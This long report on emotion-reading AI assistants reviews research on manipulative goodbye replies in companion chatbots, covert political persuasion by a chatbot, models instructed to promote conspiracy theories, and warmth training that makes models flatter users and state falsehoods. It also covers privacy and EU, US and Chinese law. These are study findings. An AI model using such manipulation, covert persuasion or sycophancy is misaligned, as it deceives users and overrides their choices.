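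One experiment tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. On average, those who received a polite goodbye sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds, while those who received "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained this effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages in the other conditions. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages in any condition. Three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

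In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the fictional company behind it. Needy or controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people chatting longest, did not have this effect, so companies can't count on complaints to reveal the most effective tactic. The tactic worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

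### Changing people's opinions

Covert influence on political opinions has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

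The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale did show a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Those with more openings for the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

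Neither De Freitas and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested face reading. The companion apps responded to a typed goodbye, and the political chatbot looked for a suitable topic. An emotion estimate could help a chatbot choose its moment, but the main obstacles in the political experiment were that suitable conversations were rare and the covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open version.

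Other studies also suggest that content matters more than tailoring. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat world championship debaters and professional canvassers, an advantage the researchers traced to how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that individually tailored messages persuaded much better than one generic message. Reading someone's face would probably add little to a political argument. It could matter more for small, immediate decisions, such as staying another minute or accepting an offer, where the goodbye experiments show that one sentence can be enough.

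### Adjusting to faces as people do

People adjust to each other's faces all the time. A teacher who sees a design student's face fall will slow down and choose kinder words, and one who never did would seem callous. On this argument, banning software from adapting to people's faces would make it ruder than any decent colleague.

The comparison supports some adaptation but doesn't show that it is harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and that models may have learned the habit from human writing. The student also has protections that the designer lacks. She can see the teacher looking at her, read the teacher's face in return, and argue.

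People seem to argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they had little reason to try to change it.

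A company also operates at a larger scale than a teacher, whose kindness is one person's habit. It can test many responses to a frown on millions of users and keep whichever earns the most money.

### Changing the manner but not the claims

One proposed rule would keep the courtesy and block the flattery: an inferred feeling may change the manner of a reply but not its claims. The assistant could use a softer tone or a different order with a discouraged designer, but it would have to tell her the same things that it would tell a cheerful one. A developer can test this by giving the assistant the same draft twice, with two different emotion estimates, and comparing the claims. For the poster, the replies might look like this:

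| Fault | Estimate "neutral" | Estimate "sad", rule kept | Estimate "sad", rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small date | "The date is too small to read across a street." | "This is close. Nobody will be able to read the date across a street, so enlarge it before you print." | "You could play with the date a little." |
| Weak contrast | "Orange on red has too little contrast." | "The orange also needs more contrast with the red." | Not mentioned |

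Limits on what a model may claim can make it less able to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote the theories. An assistant can still follow that instruction and leave out the small date, because the instruction covers only what it says.

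Developers also have to check what the finished assistant says to users, because applying the rule to the training data is not enough. In the Oxford study, researchers told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer in style while preserving the facts, and they checked a sample. The models trained on those replies still made more false claims.

Another test checks whether a reply offers comfort in place of an answer. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) had raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence from a reply and judge whether a complete answer remained. If someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, raters would delete "Take time to process this" but keep "file for unemployment today". On 130 questions that invited this failure, replies were mostly comfort 37.7% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 17% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4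 never gave such a reply, and most of the other recent leading models were at or near zero.

However, the deletion test does not catch flattery. In a separate set of 80 replies, raters found that 28 were sycophantic and that comfort had displaced the answer in 6, but only 3 had both problems. A reply can pass the test by giving the designer three useful printing tips, even if it also tells her that her poster is wonderful. The paired comparison would expose the praise if the reply to a neutral face did not include it.

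A reply's manner often can't be separated from its claims. Cutting a critique from five points to two shortens it but also removes claims. Politeness weakens claims as well. Replacing "nobody can read the date" with "you might consider a larger date" makes a defect sound like a matter of taste. Order and emphasis also affect what a tired reader takes away, even if no sentence is removed.

This problem is worse in creative work, because much of the feedback is a matter of judgement. "I love the lettering" is both a friendly remark and an assessment of the work. If the assistant says it only to users who look sad, the designer will learn something false about her lettering and won't be able to look up the right answer. The Oxford researchers chose tasks such as trivia questions because warmth can't change the correct answers. They also found early signs that warm models affirm users too much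 when giving personal advice.

Sometimes the content of a reply should change. A student who doesn't understand an explanation needs a different one, with new examples and therefore new claims. Ariel and Laban also included 35 messages from people who were distressed and wanted only comfort. Mistral 7B failed by offering these people unrequested solutions 41.9% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 22.9% and GPT-5.4 5.7%. The rule against changing content would forbid an assistant to hold back its advice from them. But they had said in words what they wanted, and an assistant can't get that from a camera.

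A narrower rule avoids some of these problems. The assistant could postpone or reword a criticism because of the designer's expression, but it would have to tell her about every serious fault, without understating it, before she acts on the draft. It could wait until she has finished her coffee to mention the date, as long as it does so before the file goes to the printer. The assistant would still have to decide which faults are serious, and it would have to do so without using the emotion estimate.

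## Privacy, consent and the law

An assistant that reads faces produces records as well as replies. The designer's two-second frown can leave a video clip, a set of face measurements, an estimate such as "angry, 0.51", and a conversation in which the assistant suddenly became gentler. Different people can see each of these records, and deleting one does not delete the others.

### Where the data goes

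| Record | What it contains | Who may be able to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames | Her face, her room and anyone walking past | The assistant's maker, its cloud host, any outside emotion service it uses |
| Face measurements | Action units, or a list of unnamed numbers | The same companies |
| Emotion estimate | A label or two numbers, with the time | The same companies, and whoever hosts the language model |
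| Conversation log | Her words, the replies and sometimes the estimate | All of these, an employer that manages her account, and a court |

A company could perhaps use the measurements to recognise the designer in other footage, even though nobody can read a list of 512 unnamed numbers. Many expression encoders were first trained to tell celebrities apart, and the numbers may still contain some of the information used to do that. Action unit scores contain much less information about who she is.

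A system that writes an emotion estimate such as "sad, 0.62" into the prompt sends it to whoever hosts the language model, even if the video never leaves the user's laptop. The estimate then stays in that company's logs for as long as it keeps them. Even a log without an estimate can reveal how the user seemed to feel. If the assistant is blunt about nine drafts and opens its tenth reply with two sentences of reassurance, someone reading the log can guess that the system judged the user to be upset.

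A court can override a company's promise to delete logs. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September.

### Processing on the laptop or on a server

Suppose the webcam records one frame a second and a compressed frame takes 100 kilobytes (an assumed figure). The amount of data that leaves the laptop depends on where the program stops working locally:

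| What the laptop sends | Data per hour | What someone holding it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 360 megabytes | Her face, her room, her visitors, and whatever later software can infer |
| One of seven emotion labels per second | About 1.3 kilobytes | A timeline of her supposed emotions |
| Only the chosen change, such as "shorten" | A few bytes | That the assistant once gave her a shorter answer |

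Stored video is riskier than a stored label because a company can analyse it again. If the designer agreed to be recorded in 2026 to get better advice on a poster, a program from 2030 could search that video for signs of illness.

Local processing limits the choice of model. A small network such as ResNet-18 runs easily on a laptop, but the largest multimodal models, which are better at combining a face with the situation, run on servers. As a compromise, the laptop can read the face and send only a short phrase or a decision, although a phrase such as "strongly knits eyebrows" is still information about the user. Local processing also does not protect the user from an employer that controls the laptop. It lets an outside expert check part of the company's promise by watching whether the program sends any pictures over the network.

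### When the estimate is wrong

In the earlier example, the designer scowled in 225 of the day's 2,000 moments. A program that logs every scowl as anger would record her as angry 11% of the time, when she was actually angry 5% of the time, and most of its entries would be false.

A colleague who is angry just as often might frown in 30% of his calm moments because he frowns when he concentrates. His log would have 605 angry entries, or 30% of the day. A manager comparing the two logs would conclude that he is angry nearly three times as often as she is. The program's error rates also differ across groups, which would add more false differences.

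False entries are hard to correct. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. But the designer's only evidence is her own account of how she felt, and the company can answer that its record accurately shows what the program estimated. Britain's data protection regulator similarly holds that an opinion is not inaccurate merely because the person it describes disagrees, provided the record makes clear that it is an opinion. A log that stores "angry" without showing that a program guessed it would be easier to challenge.

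### When the estimate is right

Better technology would create fewer false records, which would weaken many objections to emotion recognition. In her Leiden doctoral dissertation, *Emotional Privacy* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent asks what would happen if the systems worked. According to Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), she argues that protecting emotional privacy is essential for a functioning society. In a related book chapter, *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), she defends the social value of emotional expressions.

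In a hypothetical meeting, a client asks a designer to put a dancing hot dog on a festival poster. She thinks the idea is awful, but she keeps her face still and says, "Let me see how that could work." That gives her an evening to find a tactful objection or come to like the idea. If software on the shared screen displays "contempt, 0.8", the client learns what she had decided not to tell him. This harms her because the estimate is correct, so she cannot truthfully deny it.

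Her composed face also showed the client that she was willing to try. Crivelli and Fridlund see faces as tools for influencing others, and on their view that message is the main point of the expression. Software that reports her private reaction replaces her chosen message with one she did not choose.

Such a device differs from the way people ordinarily read one another. The client might have noticed a twitch without it, but he would have been unsure, and she could have read his face in return. Some people do want to be read. Someone whose facial paralysis hides their pleasure, for example, might welcome a device that announces it. Because that person has chosen the announcement, the case supports giving people control over such devices rather than letting others point them at people.

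How much this worry applies to a creative assistant depends on who receives the estimate. In the meeting, the harm came from the client seeing it. If the designer works alone and her laptop deletes the estimate after a few seconds, nobody learns anything she meant to hide. Prégent's argument is much stronger against shared screens, employers' dashboards and stored timelines than against a brief adjustment made on the user's own device.

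Accuracy also conflicts with privacy, because a program has to study a person at length to read their feelings well. Correcting a false record of those feelings therefore means collecting more revealing data about the person.

### Bystanders and people who perform

The designer may have agreed to the camera, but her partner, who walks behind her with the laundry, has not. Hume AI's service scores the two largest faces in view by default, so a colleague who leans in to look at the poster may get an emotion score too. With smart glasses, which the abstract of *Emotional privacy* mentions among the products claimed to infer feelings, nearly everyone in the camera's view is a bystander.

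A developer can limit the program to one face, but keeping to the same face requires the program to recognise its user, which means storing a template that identifies her. Following the largest face avoids the template but fails when a colleague leans in closer than the user. A plain on-off light on the camera shows bystanders that it is recording, but not that software is interpreting their expressions.

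Once the designer knows that her face steers the assistant, she may also start to smile on purpose to get a faster "carry on", or scowl to get another draft. That is harmless if she enjoys it, but the program would then treat these commands as feelings, making any estimates it stores even less reliable as a record of her mood.

Performing an emotion becomes a burden when someone else sees the results. An employee who suspects that the agency scores her enthusiasm has a reason to look enthusiastic about the hot dog all afternoon. Sociologists call displaying the feelings a job demands "emotional labour". Fifteen American workers interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) described this kind of pressure and a loss of privacy.

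### What makes consent real

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A browser prompt such as "Allow this site to use your camera?" meets few of these conditions for emotion recognition. A designer may click "Allow" to show the assistant a paper sketch, without agreeing to have her emotions inferred.

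A specific consent request would ask about emotion recognition separately and explain what the program infers, where the estimate goes and when the company deletes it. Consent is free only if the user can refuse without losing something unrelated, so an assistant that withheld its best image generator from people who keep the camera off would not be getting free consent. Users also need to see the estimates while they work, because someone who agreed in January to "a more responsive experience" can hardly judge in June whether she still agrees if she has never seen an estimate.

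A clear imbalance of power can make consent invalid even when the consent form is properly written. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after one of its schools had used face recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. The school had obtained consent, but the authority rejected it as a legal basis because pupils depend on their school. Employees depend on their employer in much the same way, so their consent to a manager's new software may also be invalid.

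### What people think of emotion recognition

Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, and Justin Buss interviewed 13 American social media users for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020). The participants mostly found emotion recognition on these platforms invasive and worried about losing control over their information.

A later survey of 395 American adults asked about emotion AI at work. Andalibi reported the results in *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024):

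| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned about privacy | 51% |
| Feared that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value | 36% |
| Feared unfair employment decisions based on the inferences | 33% |
| Saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |

The last row means that about two thirds named some actual or expected benefit, so the respondents were not simply hostile. The researchers deliberately oversampled people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with mental illness, which makes the sample good for finding out what can go wrong but less suitable for estimating national opinion. They also coded written answers, so somebody who did not mention privacy may still care about it.

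Kat Roemmich, who worked on several of these studies, later linked emotional privacy with agency and dignity in her Michigan dissertation, *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (2025). None of the three studies with Andalibi covered a creative assistant that people switch on for themselves. People may well accept such an assistant more readily than monitoring by a boss, but the figures above don't measure this.

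### The EU's definition of emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the most detailed set of rules on the subject. It defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The definition therefore covers a program that infers frustration from the designer's face, voice or posture, but not one that infers it from the typed sentence "I hate the colours". Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the European Commission also counts typing patterns as biometric data, so inferring her feelings from how hard she hits the keys would be covered too.

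Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the Act which the consultancy DATUREX reprints, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. It also excludes the mere detection of a frown, a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer emotions. The distinction resembles the one between AU4 and anger. A program that only reports "knits eyebrows" does not recognise emotions in this sense.

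But the tutor that Feng and colleagues built passes this phrase to a language model, which uses it to work out what the student is going through. Together, the two parts infer a state of mind from a face, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption. It is less clear whether confusion or concentration counts as an emotion, since the recital's examples are states such as happiness, shame and satisfaction.

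The word "purpose" in the definition is also hard to apply, because a general voice model may soften its tone in response to a trembling voice without anyone having asked it to infer anything. Google's affective dialog is closer to the definition because Google advertises that it adapts to the user's expression, though Google could still argue that matching a tone is different from identifying an emotion. The Commission covers the details of the definition in separate guidance on high-risk systems. The May 2026 version, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), has a section on emotion recognition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning authoritatively.

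### The ban at work and in education

The Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in Recital 44 include the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the technology. Consent is not an exception, so an employee cannot waive the ban.

*EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, gives examples from the Commission's guidance. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through webcams or voice analysis, and a university may not read applicants' emotions in admission tests. The ban does not stop the call centre from analysing its customers' voices, or a company from offering emotion detection in an online language course.

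The exceptions are narrow. In the Commission's view, they can cover a therapeutic device but not general monitoring of stress at work or a system for spotting burnout. An agency therefore could not defend its emotion-reading assistant by saying that it looks after staff wellbeing.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban, while Freshfields points out that the Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. A developer who follows Fridlund would build a program that predicts whether the designer is about to reject the draft. That is an intention, so whether an office could use the program may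 depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
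| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | No |

The amendments did not change the workplace ban. New bans concerning fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

The delay means that, for another year, the Act requires makers of emotion-reading assistants to do little about their products' error rates. The postponed high-risk duties are the ones that deal with quality, including managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping technical records and testing accuracy. They also provide for outside checks, and emotion recognition has its own code in the list of systems that assessors can apply to examine.

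The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Assistants change every few months, so the exemption may not last long for them, but it gives companies a reason to launch just before December 2027.

An amendment to the AI Act could reduce errors sooner. Checking whether a program misreads some ethnic groups more often requires data about ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly protects. Since July 2026, the Act has allowed developers and users of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, must not pass the ethnicity data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment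 does not require developers of systems that are not high-risk to run this check.

### The duty to inform

The duty to tell people falls on the "deployer", the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, clearly and no later than the first exposure. The Commission's examples include a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty also covers recordings that a company analyses afterwards.

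The AI Act requires the deployer to tell the designer that emotion recognition is running, but not to explain why, show her the estimates or offer an off switch. Data protection law requires a separate notice, which must give the reasons. The Commission stresses that informing people does not make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, breaking the transparency duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For breaking the workplace ban, the fine can reach €35 million or 7%. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and some have issued their own advice, such as *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition* from Slovenia's AKOS. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one company makes both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it,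 as Google and OpenAI do.

The Act also forbids manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A subscription offer timed to a tired designer's frown would probably not cause significant harm, because the designer would lose only the price of the subscription.

### The GDPR

The GDPR applies to emotion estimates whether or not they are correct. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, Nowak, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person. "Angry, 0.51" next to the designer's account name is an assessment of her, so she can ask the company for a copy of it. The company needs a legal basis for creating the estimate, must limit its use to stated purposes and may not keep it longer than it needs to.

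It is less clear whether the stricter rules for sensitive data also apply. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. If an assistant identifies the designer by her password and uses the camera only to read her expression, that protection may not apply. The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require identification, so the same video can be biometric data under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

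Health data is always sensitive, though, and the Court held in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A log that shows an unusually still face for months might suggest Parkinson's disease, so a company that keeps such a log takes a legal risk it may not have noticed.

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros. Without properly telling customers, the bank had used software to analyse recorded calls for signs of emotion and decide which dissatisfied callers its staff should ring back. Its aim was fairly benign, much like that of an assistant designed to notice frustration.

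The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package, which still had to go through the legislative process as of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Illinois and China

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers any "scan of hand or face geometry", though it has no rule about emotions. A company must tell people in writing that it collects the scan, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the data, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, which has made the law expensive for companies. Since 2024, repeated scans of one person by the same method have counted as a single violation, so a company whose assistant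 scans the designer's face 3,600 times an hour doesn't owe her damages for each scan.

Courts have disagreed about whether Illinois's biometric privacy law covers face scans that are not used to identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the law did not cover "face signatures" that could not identify the person. The same year, a federal court in Illinois let a case go ahead against HireVue, whose software had analysed job applicants' video interviews, although the company argued that it had not used the scans to identify them. An assistant that stores only action units would have a better defence than one that stores a face encoder's numerical output.

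In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Providers would have to be able to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, while protecting their privacy, and to intervene when they detect extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

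The draft therefore requires providers to estimate users' feelings, but it doesn't require a camera, and a provider could rely on the user's words and hours of use. A plain poster assistant with no personality might not be covered. The draft is not binding, and providers' actual duties depend on the wording of the final version. Still, it shows that emotion recognition can be a safety measure as well as a privacy risk, because a companion app can't detect that a user is in despair without assessing how the user feels.

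### Companies' own rules

Microsoft began withdrawing its emotion recognition technology years before most of these laws. In June 2022 it closed the emotion feature of its face service to new customers and gave existing ones until June 2023 to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and doubts about whether inferences carry over between uses, regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility purposes, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

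OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows the ban in the EU's AI Act, but it applies to customers everywhere. An agency in Texas that used OpenAI's models to score its employees' moods would therefore break its contract but not the AI Act. The rule does not cover people who use a model at home to read their own expressions.

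Contract rules like these can reach further than a national law, but a company can change them at any time. Enforcing them also depends on the company noticing a violation, which is hard if a customer sends a model the phrase "knits eyebrows" and never mentions emotions.

### One assistant, three users

Suppose a company offers the same creative assistant throughout the EU in December 2026. The assistant reads the user's face through the webcam, infers frustration or interest, and adjusts its tone.

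| | Hobbyist at home | Agency employee | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Does not apply | Applies | Applies if the institution uses or requires the assistant |
| Who must inform the user | The company, if it runs the service | Not relevant, because the use is illegal | The company, if the student uses it privately |
| High-risk duties | From December 2027 | Only for permitted medical or safety systems | From December 2027 for private use |
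| Inferring emotion from typed text | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules |

The hobbyist makes posters for friends. The assistant is legal for her, and because the company decides how the service works, it is probably the deployer and has to inform her, as in the Commission's computer game example. The GDPR also applies to the company. If she instead runs a free emotion program entirely on her own laptop, she is the one using it, for personal purposes, and has no duty to inform anybody, so a friend who sits down next to her gets no notice.

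Her position changes if she starts selling posters regularly. The Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional, so she becomes a deployer and would have to tell a visiting client about the system. It is less clear whether her kitchen table then counts as a workplace under the ban. Freshfields reports that the term covers any setting where someone works. But a freelancer who switches on the camera for her own benefit has no boss, and the ban exists largely because employers have power over their workers. A cautious company would disable the feature for business accounts, even for freelancers who want it.

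The agency employee's case is the simplest. The agency is the deployer, since employees who follow its instructions do not count as separate deployers, and it may not let the assistant infer her emotions from her face. This holds even if she likes the feature, nobody stores the estimate, or the aim is only a kinder tone. The assistant may still respond to what she types, including a message that she is frustrated. If she joins a video call with a client, the agency could in principle analyse the client's expressions after informing him, but the software would have to ignore her face.

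Whether the ban covers the student's assistant depends on who chose it. If she subscribes at home to improve her drawing, the case resembles the online language course that the Commission's guidance places outside the ban. The guidance adds that such an app becomes illegal when an educational institution requires students to use it, so the ban applies if her art school requires the assistant for a course. The guidance does not clearly settle cases in between, such as a teacher who recommends the assistant without requiring it, or a student who uses her private subscription for homework.

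## Whether a creative assistant should adapt, ask or do nothing

The designer decides what would count as a good poster, and she may change her mind halfway through. If the assistant responds to her frown, nobody can check the response against an existing answer, as they could when a student asks Aura about two kinds of statistical error.

Her frown is hard to use even when it does concern the draft. Dislike helps people improve their work, since it makes a designer try a sixth layout after five acceptable ones. In *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, a 2025 master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Wei observes that satisfied users tend to accept what the AI has made and stop exploring, while dissatisfied users keep going. If an assistant took the frown for distress and told her the draft was already strong, she might stop before finding a better layout, and she wouldn't know she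 had missed it.

### Moods and creative work

In experiments, feeling better helps creativity only a little. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (2008) combined 102 effect sizes. People in a positive mood were more creative than people in a neutral one, with a correlation of 0.15. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person in a positive mood would outscore a random person in a neutral mood about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if mood made no difference. Negative moods did not differ significantly from neutral ones (−0.03) or from positive ones (0.04). Positive moods beat neutral moods by more than they beat negative ones, probably because the three comparisons draw on different experiments.

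How activated a person is also seems to matter. *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link* (De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad, 2008) proposed a dual pathway to creativity. As the review *The Link Between Creativity, Cognition, and Creative Drives and Underlying Neural Mechanisms* summarises it, activating moods such as happiness and anger lead to more ideas, and more original ones, than subdued moods such as sadness and relaxation. Pleasant activation makes people more flexible, and unpleasant activation makes them more persistent. A cheerful designer might jump from guitars to a map of the festival field to lettering made of tent ropes, while an irritated one might draw the same guitar thirty times until one version is original enough to use.

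On this model, soothing an irritated designer could make her less persistent without making her more flexible. The instructions in *Empathic Prompting* encourage such soothing, since they prescribe a calm, reassuring tone when valence falls low enough. But some unpleasant activated states may harm creativity. The same review reports that fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity in the meta-analysis, yet it lists fear among the moods that De Dreu and colleagues found helpful. The research doesn't settle what an assistant should do for a designer who is afraid of her client.

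The right response also depends on the stage of the work. *Happy creativity*, a study of music and creative thinking, notes that positive moods appear to improve divergent thinking (coming up with many possibilities), but that their effect on convergent thinking (finding the one that works) is less clear. A mood that helps the designer sketch ten layouts may not help her choose one.

The link between mood and creativity also varies from person to person. In *Individual differences in trait creativity moderate the state-level mood-creativity relationship*, ideas scored higher on originality when people were in a more positive mood and, more weakly, when they were in a more negative one (coefficients of 0.70 and 0.23). Only positive mood was linked to more useful ideas. The strength of these links depended on people's scores on tests of creative thinking. The coefficients don't show whether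 the mood or the ideas came first, and having a good idea also cheers people up. *Positive and negative affect facilitate creativity motivation* similarly found that both positive and negative feelings raised people's motivation to be creative, positive feelings more so.

Even perfect information about the designer's mood would not be enough to decide whether an assistant should try to change it. The average benefit of a good mood is small, and gentler wording from an assistant probably affects mood less than the methods psychologists use in the laboratory.

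### Studies that sensed feelings during creative work

The closest match to the designer and her webcam is *ARNY* (Abdellahi, 2021), a dissertation from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Six graduate students furnished an office for a start-up's chief executive by taking turns with a partner to draw objects. They believed the partner was an AI, but two researchers in another room chose and drew its objects. Affectiva's software read each participant's face, and its reading determined whether the partner drew something close to the participant's last object, drew something further away, or passed. Afterwards the participants watched a recording and said how they had felt about each of the partner's 60 turns.

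| Feeling about the partner's turn | Software | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14 | 32 |
| Neutral | 26 | 15 |
| Negative | 9 | 8 |
| More than one | 11 | 5 |

The software missed more than half of the pleasure participants reported. Much of this came from two participants with unexpressive faces. On 12 of their 20 turns, it reported a neutral state when they said they had felt positive. On four turns, participants were reacting at least partly to something the partner had drawn earlier, so a program that linked the feeling to the latest object would have misidentified the cause. In a pilot session, one person tried not to show a negative face because the system was monitoring them.

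Abdellahi also found that the same move could please or annoy participants. They liked a similar object when they had a plan and felt the partner was building on it, but disliked one when they had run out of ideas and were hoping for a surprise. They welcomed a pass in the first situation and resented it in the second. Knowing that someone is annoyed is therefore not enough to know what they want instead.

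A revised partner also used Affectiva's engagement score, assuming that low engagement meant the participant wanted new ideas. Abdellahi planned to test it on 50 people, but the pandemic stopped the study after four. She had to drop one, a woman who smiled and laughed at unpleasant moments. The remaining three were young white men studying computer science, and the recruitment had asked for people with expressive faces. Each furnished one office with the responsive partner and another with a partner that chose at random whether to draw something similar or different.

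All three participants preferred the responsive partner, rating it 4, 3 and 4 out of 5 and the random one 2, 1 and 3. An interior designer who didn't know how the partners differed also gave higher scores to the offices made with the responsive partner (2.4, 3.6 and 3.8 against 1.4, 1.4 and 3.4). The results are encouraging, but three people is a very small sample, and a random partner is a weak comparison. The responsive partner also always worked on a start-up manager's office and the random one on a professor's, so the rooms may explain part of the difference.

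One of the three shows how an engagement score can mislead. When the random partner put a dog in the professor's office, he gave up on the brief, added a bone, a clock and an axe, and invented a medieval story to amuse himself. Affectiva recorded him as more engaged than with the responsive partner. Abdellahi fairly counts this as annoyance leading to a creative solution, but the interior designer rated the office only 1.4.

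Wei used EEG instead of a camera. Students designed a chair and a lamp by chatting with an image generator while wearing a headset with 14 electrodes. Each new image filled the screen for five seconds while the headset's software scored the wearer's excitement and interest. A rise in excitement of at least 10% since the previous image counted as approval, though a very high or very low interest score could override this. After two rounds of exploration, the assistant edited its last prompt if the student's scores counted as approval and wrote a new one otherwise. In the comparison session, the program calculated the same scores but followed a fixed routine without using them.

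The 31 participants with usable data rated the images half a point higher on a ten-point scale when the assistant used the signal (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.91). The statistical model explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Judging from the published figures, the model also seems to have treated about 470 ratings as independent although they came from 31 people, so the interval is approximate. Measured excitement did not differ between the two versions, but it was higher in the second session.

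The half-point difference may have little to do with brain signals. The version that used them could edit an existing prompt, while the fixed version seems to have rewritten the prompt every time. Participants said that the adaptive assistant remembered their requirements and that the other one "jumped". Editing and rewriting would feel that way whatever triggered them. A better control would have switched between editing and rewriting at random, or in response to a signal recorded from somebody else. Some participants also liked the jumps. One asked the fixed version for a small change of shape, got an unexpected style instead, and was happy to stop there.

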